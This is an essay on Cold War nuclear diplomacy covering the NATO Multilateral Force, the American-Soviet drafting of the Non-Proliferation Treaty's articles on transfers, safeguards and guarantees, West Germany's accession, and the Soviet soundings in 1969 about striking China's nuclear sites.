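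Sailors of several nationalities would serve on every ship, so that no government could withdraw its share of the fleet or use it alone. Britain and the United States also planned to assign some of their bombers and submarines to NATO, but these would keep national crews, and each country could withdraw its own in an emergency. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* requested approval to test mixed crews on an American guided-missile destroyer. West Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Britain had agreed to send men.

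NATO never settled the launch procedure. In Frankel's account, an order to fire would have needed the American president and at least two other leaders of participating countries, which would have given the United States a veto. But American officials also wanted a "European clause" that would leave open the possibility of change. Under the version President Johnson approved in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), the United States would reconsider the force's charter if the major European nations ever united under a central authority able to decide on nuclear use. Any revision would need the consent of every member, so Washington could still refuse to give up its veto.

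### A restraint on West Germany, or a first step to a German bomb

The American government wanted to keep its near-monopoly of nuclear weapons in the West while giving its allies some part in managing them. It hoped that a joint fleet, the Multilateral Force (MLF), would discourage France from building its own nuclear force and lead Britain to give up the one it had, so that no West German government would be tempted to follow them. The plan became more urgent in January 1963, when France kept Britain out of the Common Market and signed a treaty of cooperation with West Germany. American officials feared that France and West Germany might secretly work together on a bomb, and they used the MLF to court the West German government.

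This rested on a prediction that a rich country in the path of a Soviet attack would eventually insist on a say over nuclear weapons. Ludwig Erhard, the West German chancellor, lent it some support in the autumn of 1964 when he suggested, first privately and then in public, that Bonn and Washington should go ahead by themselves if the other allies would not join. Johnson warned him against it. The suggestion showed that Bonn wanted a nuclear role, but it also made the fleet look like the German-American project its opponents had always said it was.

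The Soviets argued that any German share in the force would grow. Dobrynin predicted in 1963 that West Germany would first press for majority voting in place of unanimity, which would remove the American veto. Gromyko made a broader case when he met Rusk in New York on 5 December 1964. Rusk offered to include arrangements that would prevent the force from leading to a German bomb. Gromyko replied that the Soviet Union could not rely on assurances, locks or technical devices, because all of them depended on policy. West Germany did not accept its post-war borders, and he said that Moscow would regard the force in any form as a "hostile act". He had a fair point, since the European clause showed that the Americans were already planning for a possible change in the rules.

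In private, Khrushchev had been more relaxed. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, told his party's central committee in November 1964 that Khrushchev had not expected the fleet to alter the balance of power. Khrushchev even saw some use in the fleet, Gomułka said, because tying West Germany to the United States would restrain the West Germans and make them less likely to turn to France for nuclear weapons. Gomułka was justifying Khrushchev's removal from office the month before, so he had a motive to make him sound soft on Germany. But Alberque cites a Soviet message of October 1963 that is consistent with Gomułka's account. In it, Khrushchev told his allies in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing if a non-proliferation agreement constrained West Germany. Gomułka protested fiercely, and the East German government asked Moscow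 at least to keep attacking the MLF in public. Within weeks Gromyko was warning Kennedy of dire consequences if West Germans got access to nuclear weapons, though he added that Moscow would sign a treaty if the Americans dropped the fleet.

### Opposite conditions from Moscow and Bonn

In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously passed an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons and other states would not acquire it. Both superpowers voted for the resolution but read it differently. According to *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a formerly secret history that the State Department released in 2018, the United States thought a ban on transferring "control" would allow both the MLF and the continued presence of American warheads on allied territory.

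Rusk proposed a joint declaration along these lines to Gromyko in March 1962. Gromyko objected that it would let German troops under NATO command have nuclear arms, and he also wanted to forbid transfers through third parties or military organisations. In May 1963 the Soviet government asked for a ban on "group international control" and on any access, even temporary or incidental.

Bonn set the opposite condition. Its foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, said that West Germany could promise not to acquire nuclear weapons only after the MLF existed. By the end of 1964 American officials assumed that West Germany would not sign a treaty before then, and they knew that the Soviet Union would not sign one afterwards. The United States therefore could not have both the MLF and a treaty unless Moscow or Bonn gave way.

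### The arms control agency against the State Department

The plan's main champions were the State Department's policy planners and George Ball, the under secretary of state. In April 1964 Johnson told them to try to finish the negotiations by the end of the year, but without forcing the project on anyone. This put the treaty second, and ACDA, the arms control agency, spent the rest of 1964 trying to reverse that order.

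In May Foster suggested to the cabinet-level Committee of Principals that a treaty could avoid the problem by leaving out transfers and only forbidding non-nuclear states to manufacture nuclear weapons. His deputy, Adrian Fisher, argued in June that waiting might ruin the MLF too, because West Germany would not be content with a share in a fleet if other countries were building their own bombs. ACDA thought India, Israel and Sweden were the most likely to start. The other principals were not persuaded. Rusk pointed out that West Germany wanted China to sign any treaty, and he doubted that the Senate would approve one that China had not signed.

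Foster tried again in August, with China's first test expected soon. He suggested a letter promising Moscow that the European clause would not increase the number of independent decision-makers with nuclear weapons. The State Department answered that this would damage relations with Bonn and give Moscow leverage over the force without making a treaty more likely, since the Soviets would keep rejecting any text that allowed the MLF. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed a bigger effort on non-proliferation while the MLF talks were at a critical stage.

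The argument continued after China's test in October. At a meeting on 23 November, Rusk, who had refused three years earlier to help India get a bomb, asked whether the United States should keep opposing proliferation at all. He wondered whether it might sometimes be better for Japan and India to have their own nuclear weapons against China. In the end he agreed that the policy should continue.

The MLF suffered a setback when Labour won the British election of October 1964, because the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, did not want the mixed-crew fleet. He proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, made up mainly of British bombers and of British and American submarines, with a smaller mixed-crew element for the non-nuclear allies. Neither force was ever created, and Franz Josef Strauss, a West German politician, joked that the British proposal had torpedoed the MLF.

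Just before Wilson visited Washington in December, Johnson asked his advisers why Kennedy had been so careful about the MLF. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, replied that Kennedy had not thought it worth having if it took intense American pressure to get it. Bundy still favoured pressing Wilson hard, but he set out the opposing case at length. De Gaulle was hostile, most professional soldiers were cool at best, and Bundy knew of no firm supporter in the Senate. He thought Soviet opposition was mostly tactical, though it rested on real fear of Germany. If Johnson went "half steam ahead", Bundy wrote, there would probably be no MLF, but nobody could blame him alone, and there would be time for a "gradual and ceremonial burial".

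Johnson more or less took this course. On 17 December he ordered American officials not to press for a binding agreement or give the impression that the United States was in a hurry or forcing its views on Europe. According to Alberque, Johnson had the order leaked so that both Moscow and the enthusiasts in the State Department would take notice. Some of the enthusiasts kept lobbying the allies anyway, and he learned of it only later.

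The following month Gilpatric's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation urged the government to seek a treaty without waiting for a decision on any Atlantic force, as ACDA had wanted. It also recommended strong pressure on West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden to join the treaty. But the members could not agree whether West Germany needed the fleet. Several thought something like it might be essential to keep Bonn from acquiring its own bomb, while others expected closer consultation to be enough. A third group wanted more emphasis on German reunification, which Bonn could hardly hope to achieve if it had nuclear weapons. The committee therefore called for an urgent search for alternatives but did not recommend giving up the force.

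### The American and Soviet drafts of 1965

On 17 August 1965 the United States presented a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the American and Soviet delegates co-chaired. Canada, Italy and Britain supported it, according to the United Nations report on the session. The Soviet government sent its own text, the *U.S.S.R. Draft Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1965), to the General Assembly on 24 September. Both drafts would have barred nuclear states from helping others to make nuclear weapons, but they differed on what they would allow an alliance to do.

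| Subject | American draft, August 1965 | Soviet draft, September 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a state | Forbids putting weapons under the national control of a non-nuclear state | Forbids transfer in any form to the ownership or control of a non-nuclear state |
| Transfer to an alliance | Forbids using an alliance as a route to national control, but does not forbid ownership by the alliance itself | Forbids transfer to groups of states, and any right for non-nuclear states to share in ownership, control or use |
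| Allied troops | No separate rule | Forbids giving their units control over the weapons, or over where they are placed and how they are used, even under alliance command |
| New decision-makers | Forbids any increase in the total number of states and organisations with independent power to use nuclear weapons | No separate rule, because groups of states could have no such power |
| Safeguards | Members would cooperate in applying international safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities | None |

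The American rule on new decision-makers closely resembled the promise Foster had wanted to give Moscow a year earlier. It allowed the MLF as long as the United States kept its veto, because the fleet could not then fire independently. It also allowed a united Europe to run a force without an American veto, provided that Britain or France gave up its own weapons to that force, so that the number of decision-makers did not rise. The Soviet draft ruled out both arrangements.

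It also threatened NATO's existing nuclear sharing, because the clause on troops would have ended allied crews' role in delivering American warheads, or at least put it in doubt. Dobrynin had not objected to these arrangements in 1963, so Moscow was probably asking for more than it expected to get. The White House responded to the wider debate in November by repeating that all such warheads remained in American custody and that nobody could use them without the president's authority.

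On 19 November the General Assembly voted 93 to none, with five abstentions, to call for a treaty "void of any loop-holes" that might let states spread nuclear weapons directly or indirectly. The resolution did not mention the MLF, and each superpower could claim that its own draft met this requirement.

### How the plan lapsed

By this time few governments were still pursuing the fleet. The eight-nation group that had been planning it in Paris stopped work in May 1965, after Belgium and Turkey pulled out. At the end of that month McNamara proposed that a small committee of NATO defence ministers discuss how the allies could take part in nuclear planning. Soviet delegates in Geneva protested that this too would give West Germany a hand in nuclear strategy. The committee first met on 27 November and set up working groups on intelligence, communications and nuclear planning. West Germany sat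 on the planning group with the United States, Britain, Italy and Turkey.

Erhard made one more attempt in December 1965, when he brought Johnson a paper proposing a "hardware" solution, meaning some form of shared weapons and not only shared discussion. When their joint statement left out the MLF, Frankel declared it dead. This was slightly premature, because Johnson agreed that American, British and West German officials should study Erhard's idea in the new year. According to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to its published documents on Western Europe, France's withdrawal from NATO's integrated command in March 1966 then took up most of the allies' attention. In April, Bundy's successor, Walt Rostow, told Johnson that his senior advisers agreed they needed to concentrate on consultation. McNamara wanted to leave out the European clause as well, according to an editorial note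 to the *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* (1966).

In December 1966 NATO made the arrangement permanent by creating the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met on 6 April 1967, as *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence* notes. Its forerunner had already studied the Soviet nuclear threat, the forces available and the likely results of a nuclear war, and had planned to study targets next. West German ministers thus gained regular access to American nuclear planning, but no share in the ownership of the weapons or power to fire them. They still wanted a firmer right to be consulted before anyone used nuclear weapons, and Johnson approved arrangements for this in March 1968.

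### A concession to Moscow, or a failure among allies

Johnson does not seem to have given up the MLF to please the Soviet Union. His order of December 1964 is about Britain, West Germany and France, and does not mention the Soviet Union. He still saw a joint force as a way to reduce the danger of a "separate nuclear adventure by the Germans", and was ready to accept one if the Europeans wanted it. ACDA did want to clear the way for a treaty, but it had repeatedly lost the argument that year. The timing could suggest otherwise, since the order came twelve days after Gromyko's threat to Rusk, and Alberque links the two. Foster also claimed that Kennedy had been willing to trade the fleet for Soviet help against China.

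The American draft of August 1965 is stronger evidence. If Johnson had given up the fleet to get a treaty, this was the time to use that concession, but his negotiators presented a text that carefully left room for the fleet. The MLF seems to have failed because Britain and France opposed it, most of the other allies had little enthusiasm for it, and Johnson did not want a hard fight over it in the Senate. Soviet pressure probably contributed indirectly. Bundy noticed that Moscow's warnings about Germany appealed to liberals in every Western country, and Frankel thought its threats of countermeasures had some effect.

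The Americans had therefore shelved the fleet without a Soviet concession, but Moscow had no guarantee that they would not revive it. Through 1965 and into 1966, Washington defended its legal right to create a joint force, partly for fear of offending Bonn, although nobody was building one. Johnson could still trade that right for a treaty, and he gave up most of it in the autumn of 1966, when the two sides worked out a ban on transferring nuclear weapons to any recipient.

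## The joint American and Soviet draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–1970

By the summer of 1966 both superpowers wanted a non-proliferation treaty, although they agreed on little else. The U.S. Department of State says relations made little progress during the Johnson years, partly because the new Soviet leaders reacted with hostility to the American escalation in Vietnam. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian study, a dispute about transferring nuclear weapons or control over them stalled the talks for almost three years. In June 1966 Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet delegate in Geneva, privately suggested that the only way out might be general wording that each side could interpret somewhat differently. The negotiators had found such wording by December.

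### Words for Article I

NATO's existing nuclear sharing made the drafting difficult. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of ACDA, the American arms control agency, Rusk tried to draft a ban on "physical access" to nuclear weapons. He abandoned it once officials realised how much access allied forces already had to American warheads, despite American custody and electromechanical locks. Soviet diplomats wanted a written guarantee against the MLF, the jointly owned NATO fleet. They said privately that they did not want to upset the existing arrangements or stop the allies from consulting each other.

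In late July Adrian Fisher, ACDA's deputy director, gave the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, a short text that banned transfers of nuclear weapons to any non-nuclear state. Roshchin thought it too general, because it would still let a nuclear state give weapons to an alliance. Fisher had presented the text as a personal idea, so neither government had to defend or reject it. He and William Foster, his superior, did much of their later work with Roshchin in the same way. The American and Soviet delegates, who co-chaired the Geneva disarmament conference, met privately to draft language "ad referendum", meaning it bound nobody until both governments approved it.

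Rusk and Gromyko discussed the problem in New York on 22 September. Rusk promised that the United States would not give nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries, help them build any, or let them fire American ones. Gromyko wanted the treaty to ban transfers through alliances as well. According to a Soviet record in the University of Maryland's UMD Digital Archive, he said that his government would immediately sign a ban on direct and indirect transfer, and that "indirect" meant through military blocs.

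Foster and Roshchin then tried to put this into words. On 24 September they considered a ban on transfers "directly, or indirectly through military alliances". Roshchin wanted to change "through" to "to", so that an alliance could not own weapons either. Foster objected that this would make a painful matter worse for West Germany. The State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, suggested not naming the recipients at all, which led to another option, a ban on transfer "to any recipient whatsoever".

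On 28 September the negotiators first tentatively agreed to forbid transfer to non-nuclear states "either individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance". Fisher told the White House that this would rule out the MLF as previously planned, and that Moscow would accept nothing weaker. Washington rejected it anyway. Johnson was willing to promise that the United States would keep its weapons, but he would not sign a treaty that treated the alliance as if it did not exist. He also wanted to remain free to make arrangements that might one day be needed "to restrain certain allies".

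On 10 October Rusk offered Gromyko the phrase "any recipient whatsoever", and Gromyko refused it because it did not expressly exclude shared control. Five weeks later Roshchin put the same phrase into a Soviet draft, but Foster would not accept the words about groups of states that Roshchin had added. The Soviets dropped those words on 25 November, and on 5 December Roshchin indicated that Moscow was ready to settle.

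In Article I, a nuclear state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly. It also promises not to help any non-nuclear state make or acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Because "any recipient" includes an alliance, Article I prohibited NATO's proposed Multilateral Force (MLF) without naming it. The wording also barred the United States from giving Britain finished weapons, which American law already prohibited. The United States could still help Britain with its own weapons, because the ban on assistance covered only help to non-nuclear states.

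### What the Americans told their allies and Moscow

Rusk and Gromyko had agreed that the treaty would state only what it prohibited. The American government took this to mean that it permitted everything else, and from December 1966 it explained to its main allies what that covered. On 28 April 1967 Foster gave Roshchin the explanations as a list of questions from allies, with the American answers:

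- The treaty covers bombs and warheads. The United States could still transfer the aircraft and missiles that carry them.
- NATO members could consult and plan together on nuclear defence, as long as nobody transferred weapons or control over them.
- American warheads could stay on allied territory, because they would remain under American control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". The treaty would then no longer apply.
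- A united European state could inherit the nuclear weapons of Britain or France if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy. A looser European defence community could not.

The wartime answer mattered most for the existing arrangements, since allied crews were to deliver some of the warheads in a war. Foster also told the NATO allies that "control" meant the independent power to use nuclear weapons, which no ally would have while the American president had to approve their use. A document published by the National Security Archive records a remaining worry that Moscow could use the word "indirectly" against the consultations in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group. Foster replied that he and Rusk had already discussed consultation with the Soviets.

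The Soviet response had been predictable since February, when Oleg Grinevsky, Roshchin's deputy, explained that the Americans could have their own opinions about a future European state. He said Moscow would have to reject those opinions if Washington stated them publicly, because it could not openly accept West German "access" to nuclear weapons. On 11 May Foster told Roshchin that Washington did not need any Soviet comment, but that official opposition would cause "very serious problems". Later that month Roshchin replied that unilateral interpretations would not bind the Soviet Union, and that he was not formally commenting on whether they were correct. Foster chose to treat this as the ordinary legal point that one country cannot bind another, and the talks went on.

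Both governments had good reasons to leave the matter there. The Americans could tell Bonn and the Senate that Moscow had seen their answers and still wanted the treaty. The Soviets had a text that ruled out the MLF, and they never had to approve a West German role in NATO's nuclear plans. A more precise treaty would have forced one of them to give way in public. But they had left open what the treaty would mean in a war or in a united Europe, and West German officials saw the risk. In February 1967 Bonn asked for interpretations as binding as the treaty itself, so that Moscow could not later claim to have understood it differently, but did not get them. Even so, the ambiguity lasted, and PIR Center notes that nuclear sharing did not become a prominent issue for decades.

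### The blank article on safeguards

The Soviet draft of 1965 had contained no safeguards, and the United States had at one point been willing to omit them if Moscow objected, according to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Position Paper*. By late 1966 the Americans considered safeguards essential, partly because they doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without them. In early December Roland Timerbaev, another Soviet delegate, told the Americans that Moscow had also come to consider safeguards desirable.

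The Americans and Soviets disagreed about who should inspect Western Europe. West Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged to Euratom, a nuclear energy community with its own inspectors. The Soviets objected that this meant members of one military bloc inspecting each other, and insisted on inspection by the IAEA. The West Germans feared that East European inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and that France, which would not sign the treaty, would gain an advantage by escaping inspection. In March 1967 Foster also pointed out the practical difficulty that the IAEA had only 12 inspectors.

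The United States proposed that the IAEA should check Euratom's system and take over if the two organisations could not agree within three years on how to do this. Euratom's members called this deadline a "guillotine", and Roshchin objected that the plan still relied on Euratom. By June the co-chairmen had agreed on nearly everything else, so they decided to present a treaty with Article III blank. Moscow took two months to approve the draft, apparently because of the Arab-Israeli war in June, and then declined to submit a joint document with the United States, so on 24 August 1967 the two delegations submitted separate but identical texts.

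Belgium helped to find the solution by suggesting in July that each non-nuclear state be allowed to make its safeguards agreement with the IAEA alone or in association with others. In August a Soviet diplomat told a British colleague that Euratom was useful for keeping the Germans from making nuclear weapons, and that Moscow could accommodate it if the article named only the IAEA. The complete drafts of 18 January 1968, again separate and identical, required IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities of non-nuclear parties, which could conclude the agreements "individually or together with other States". Euratom's members could thus negotiate as a group under an article that did not mention Euratom, much as Article I dealt with the MLF without mentioning alliances.

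### What the non-nuclear states won and lost

The other delegations in Geneva played little part in this drafting, and several resented it. They proposed amendments in the autumn of 1967 and waited weeks for an answer, because Moscow would not release the agreed replies until the safeguards dispute was over. The Romanian delegate complained that there was no dialogue at all. The non-nuclear states still won several changes, both in Geneva and in the General Assembly the following spring.

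| Subject | What some non-nuclear states asked for | What the final treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Mexico wanted a duty to negotiate a test ban, an end to weapons production and the removal of stockpiles | Article VI requires negotiations in good faith on "effective measures", with no list or deadline |
| Civil nuclear energy | Mexico wanted a duty on advanced states to contribute to its development elsewhere | Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and states able to help must "co-operate in contributing" |
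| Nuclear explosions for engineering | Brazil wanted the right to develop its own devices | Article V offers the benefits through the nuclear states, without a charge for research |
| Duration | Italy wanted a fixed term, after which any member could leave | The treaty runs for 25 years, after which a majority decides how long to extend it |
| Safeguards | Sweden and India wanted them to cover the nuclear states too | Article III applies them only to non-nuclear states |
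| Protection from nuclear attack | Romania wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, and Nigeria wanted a duty to defend them | The treaty contains neither |

Many diplomats later described the treaty as a grand bargain, in which the non-nuclear states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for civil nuclear technology (Article IV) and a promise of disarmament (Article VI). Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) doubt this in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, a set of reviews of recent historical research. Francis Gavin writes that it is unclear whether either superpower took its duties under the two articles very seriously. Eliza Gheorghe is persuaded by the historian Dane Swango's argument that Article IV was a small concession for Washington, since it largely continued existing American policy on nuclear aid.

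The Soviet delegation proposed an article on peaceful uses in May 1967. Foster at first wanted to hold it back as a later concession, because he preferred the non-nuclear states to argue about peaceful uses rather than attack mandatory safeguards. Fisher and Roshchin quickly agreed that the disarmament article should avoid specific measures, but Fisher wanted it to call for "verifiable" agreements and Roshchin refused. They resolved this by removing "agreements" and promising negotiations on "effective measures", which committed both governments to less.

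The superpowers made a more substantial concession on duration. The August 1967 draft had no time limit, and Rusk had warned the Italians that a five-year treaty would lead to "eight-month pregnancies", with countries preparing their bombs for the day it expired. The January draft set the term at 25 years. The co-chairmen also accepted the possibility of a review conference every five years, which Moscow had opposed in November. In the final text, these conferences could examine progress on the aims in the preamble, including disarmament. The non-nuclear states could not compel the superpowers to disarm, but they gained regular opportunities to complain and a vote in 1995 on whether the treaty should continue.

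In June 1967 Gromyko acknowledged to Rusk that the treaty was discriminatory and said they should simply admit it. In December the United States and Britain tried to soften the inequality by offering to open their own civil nuclear plants to inspection, but the Soviet Union made no such offer.

### Resolution 255 and the vote

India was the hardest state to satisfy. It bordered a nuclear China and belonged to neither alliance. Moscow had proposed that nuclear states pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear treaty members that had none on their territory. The pledge was of little use to India because China would not sign the treaty. The Americans disliked it because it would have excluded allies, such as West Germany, that had American warheads on their soil.

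India wanted a promise of help against nuclear attack, and in April 1967 L. K. Jha, the Indian prime minister's secretary, showed American officials a declaration that the Soviets had drafted for India. Under the declaration, a nuclear attack or threat would create a new situation in which the nuclear members of the Security Council would have to act immediately. Rusk was wary of going further, and told Gromyko in June that he did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which might side with China, just to get India's signature on the treaty. In August an American negotiator suggested to Roshchin that the draft given to Jha came closer to something both governments could accept.

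Security Council Resolution 255, adopted on 19 June 1968, closely follows that draft. It also welcomes the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to provide or support immediate assistance to a non-nuclear member of the treaty that faces nuclear attack or threats. But they would act through the Council under the UN Charter, so a permanent member could veto the action. A year earlier, India's foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, had complained that his country could be bombed out of existence before the United Nations finished debating. India abstained on the resolution and never signed the treaty.

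On 11 March 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft for the first time, and they revised it again during the General Assembly's debate. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, among them France, India and Brazil. The two superpowers, Britain and dozens of other countries signed it on 1 July. China could have joined as a nuclear state, because the treaty gives that status to any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but Beijing had already denounced the 1967 draft as a "hoax" and an example of American-Soviet "collusion".

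### West Germany's signature

Each superpower took responsibility for its own allies, and Moscow's job was easier. Gromyko said in September 1966 that he had not even discussed the private talks with Soviet allies. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered that month to accept IAEA inspection if West Germany did. Romania was the only communist state at the Geneva conference to withhold support from the 1967 draft, and it still signed the treaty in July 1968.

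The Americans spent much of 1967 dealing with West German objections to the treaty. Willy Brandt, who became foreign minister in December 1966, favoured a treaty and told Rusk to forget the "European clause", the old plan for a future European nuclear force. But he was not sure he could persuade the cabinet. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, and Gerhard Schröder, now defence minister, were both hostile. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger was angry about a 1965 article in which Foster had accepted that a successful non-proliferation policy might erode alliances. In February 1967 Kiesinger publicly accused the superpowers of "nuclear complicity".

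Bonn then presented a long list of demands. It wanted a special status for countries with civil reactors, a treaty lasting five or ten years, the right to withdraw immediately in the face of nuclear blackmail, and a secret understanding about NATO and European defence. Foster feared that meeting all these demands would produce a treaty acceptable to the Germans and no one else. He refused most of them but supplied the interpretations described above and a clause supporting automatic instruments in place of some human inspectors. Rusk promised in writing on 17 April that the United States would supply nuclear fuel for German reactors, subject to safeguards and approval by Congress. The same day West Germany's ambassador said that Bonn's two main concerns, disarmament and civil nuclear energy, had been "taken care of entirely".

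The Americans also put pressure on West Germany. John McCloy, an American envoy, told Kiesinger that Johnson greatly resented his speech, and American officials warned the Germans that they would be blamed if the talks failed. On 20 April the NATO allies let the Americans go ahead, but the West German and Italian representatives made clear that they were not yet committed to any text.

Kiesinger never signed the treaty, but Brandt did on 28 November 1969, a month after he became chancellor. Roshchin had called West German membership essential, and in 1966 Foster had suggested that neither superpower complete its ratification until the countries they most wanted had joined. In the end the superpowers settled for West Germany's signature and did not wait for it to ratify. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had delayed the US Senate's approval. On 5 March 1970 both superpowers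 deposited their ratifications and the treaty came into force. West Germany ratified only in 1975, after Euratom had reached its agreement with the IAEA.

### Verdier's account of bribes and threats

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argues that such private deals were part of the design. A single treaty takes little effort to negotiate, but its terms are the same for everyone, so terms generous enough for the most reluctant country would give all the others more than they need to join. Separate deals avoid this waste, but each takes time and effort. Verdier concludes that the superpowers can best limit both their concessions and their effort by dividing countries into three groups. Those that lose little by giving up the bomb join on the treaty's terms. Those that lose more also need a security guarantee, aid or a threat.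 The most reluctant are too hard to win over, so the superpowers leave them out and punish them.

In Verdier's model, two neighbouring rivals each decide whether to arm. Let *z* be the strength of their rivalry, *c* the cost of building weapons, *a* the reward for joining and *d* the penalty for staying out. A country whose rival also disarms gets *a* if it joins and keeps its word. If it stays out and arms, it gains an advantage worth *z* but pays *c* and *d*. It therefore joins only if

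*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

The superpowers must offer states a larger reward for joining when rivalry is fiercer, but can offer less when the penalty is heavier. They must also deter members from cheating in secret, which takes a larger reward or a harsher punishment when inspectors are likely to miss the violation.

Verdier tested the idea against the dates when countries ratified the treaty. In the preferred version, which covers 157 countries, a defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate of ratification by 71 per cent, and a lasting rivalry with another state cut it by 41 per cent. American aid made little difference. The estimates exclude the Latin American members of the Rio Pact, which were puzzlingly slow to join despite their American guarantee. Until Verdier treated them separately, the effects of guarantees and rivalries were not statistically significant.

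The result for guarantees is also weaker evidence of bribery than it looks, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact were more than a decade old in 1968 and their members had not received protection in return for signing. They may have joined quickly because they already felt safe, or because they depended on a patron that wanted them to join. West Germany fits the middle group better, since its fuel assurance and interpretations were inducements to join this treaty. Although it already had an American guarantee, it took seven years to ratify.

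Verdier also treats the nuclear powers as a single player, which leaves their dealings with each other out of the model. That is reasonable for explaining why other countries joined, but it assumes the agreement that Foster and Roshchin took so long to reach.

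## Soviet hints of a strike on China and offers of joint action, 1969–1973

The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided no way to deal with China, which already had the bomb and refused to sign. In 1969, before either superpower had finished ratifying the treaty, Soviet officials began asking foreigners how they would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. American officials had put similar questions to Moscow in 1963 and 1964. President Richard Nixon, who had taken office in January, had to decide how to answer.

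### Border fighting and a small arsenal

China and the Soviet Union had argued for years over islands in the rivers between them. On the night of 1 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on one of them, Zhenbao in the Ussuri river, and the next morning opened fire on Soviet border guards. Gerson argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was massing troops near China. American commanders in the Pacific believed that Soviet forces in the border region had doubled in three years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment*.

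The ambush had the opposite effect. On 15 March Soviet troops used tanks, aircraft and about 10,000 artillery rounds in a nine-hour battle for the island. Soviet leaders seem to have reasoned that if China would attack while it was so much weaker, they could not predict what it might do later.

China had been a nuclear power for less than five years. The CIA thought it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a Soviet first strike might have destroyed. In November 1968 Mao told an Australian communist that China was, in a sense, still a "non-nuclear power". American officials had hoped in 1963 to stop China from getting the bomb. By 1969 it was too late for that, but an attack could still set the programme back before China had enough weapons to be sure of retaliating.

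Soviet leaders combined threats with offers of border talks. On 21 March Alexei Kosygin, the premier, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio had been broadcasting in Mandarin that Soviet nuclear missiles could reach almost anywhere and that China had none. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the western region where China tested its nuclear bombs.

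### Davydov's question

Five days later Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam expert in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, identifies Davydov as a KGB officer.

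According to Stearman's record of the conversation, Davydov insisted that the question was serious. He argued that an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao so badly that dissident officers and party officials might take power in Beijing. He then asked what Washington would do if China appealed for American help, and whether it would try to take advantage of the situation. He explained the ambush in Xinjiang as a signal to the Chinese that they "couldn't continue to get away with" provocations.

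Stearman was surprised and answered cautiously. He said he could not predict exactly what his government would do, but he thought it would view a major conflict with "considerable concern" and would certainly want to stay out of it. His answer contained no threat, and Moscow could have taken it to mean that the United States would stand aside.

Davydov was optimistic about both how long a strike would set back China's nuclear programme and how it would affect Mao's position. Robert Johnson of the State Department had estimated in 1964 that China could rebuild its nuclear sites within four or five years. Academic consultants who met State Department officials on 29 August 1969 expected a Soviet attack to inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen Mao.

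William Rogers, the secretary of state, did not take the question very seriously. In a memorandum to Nixon of 10 September, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, he wrote that Davydov was most unlikely to know what Soviet leaders were discussing and probably had orders to collect American views on China. The press had already discussed a strike, and a few days before the lunch some congressional interns had asked Davydov what the United States should do in a Sino-Soviet war, so he had already had reason to think through his arguments. Rogers called his questions, and some remarks by other Soviet visitors in Boston, "curiosities rather than signals". His analysts put the chance of an attack on the nuclear sites at "substantially less than fifty-fifty", because the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese bomb and might start a war they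 were not ready for.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed. He wrote on a staff paper that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", but added that this did not prove they meant to attack. Two days before Davydov's lunch, Allen Whiting had told him that an attack was becoming more likely. Whiting, the China specialist who had doubted the CIA's late date for China's first test in 1964, had since left the State Department but had seen secret intelligence on the Soviet build-up.

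### Other soundings

Davydov made the fullest case for an attack, but other Soviet citizens had been raising the subject since the spring. Most of the examples below come from Rogers's memorandum.

| Date in 1969 | Who spoke, and to whom | What they asked or said |
|---|---|---|
| March or April | Kosygin's son-in-law and a Soviet professor, to an American in Boston | The Soviet Union would have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal |
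| June | A science editor of the newspaper *Izvestia*, to an American diplomat in Moscow | How would the United States react to an attack on China? |
| June | A Soviet leader, to foreign communists in Moscow | The Soviet Union could deal China a mortal blow, but would do so only as an extreme defensive measure |
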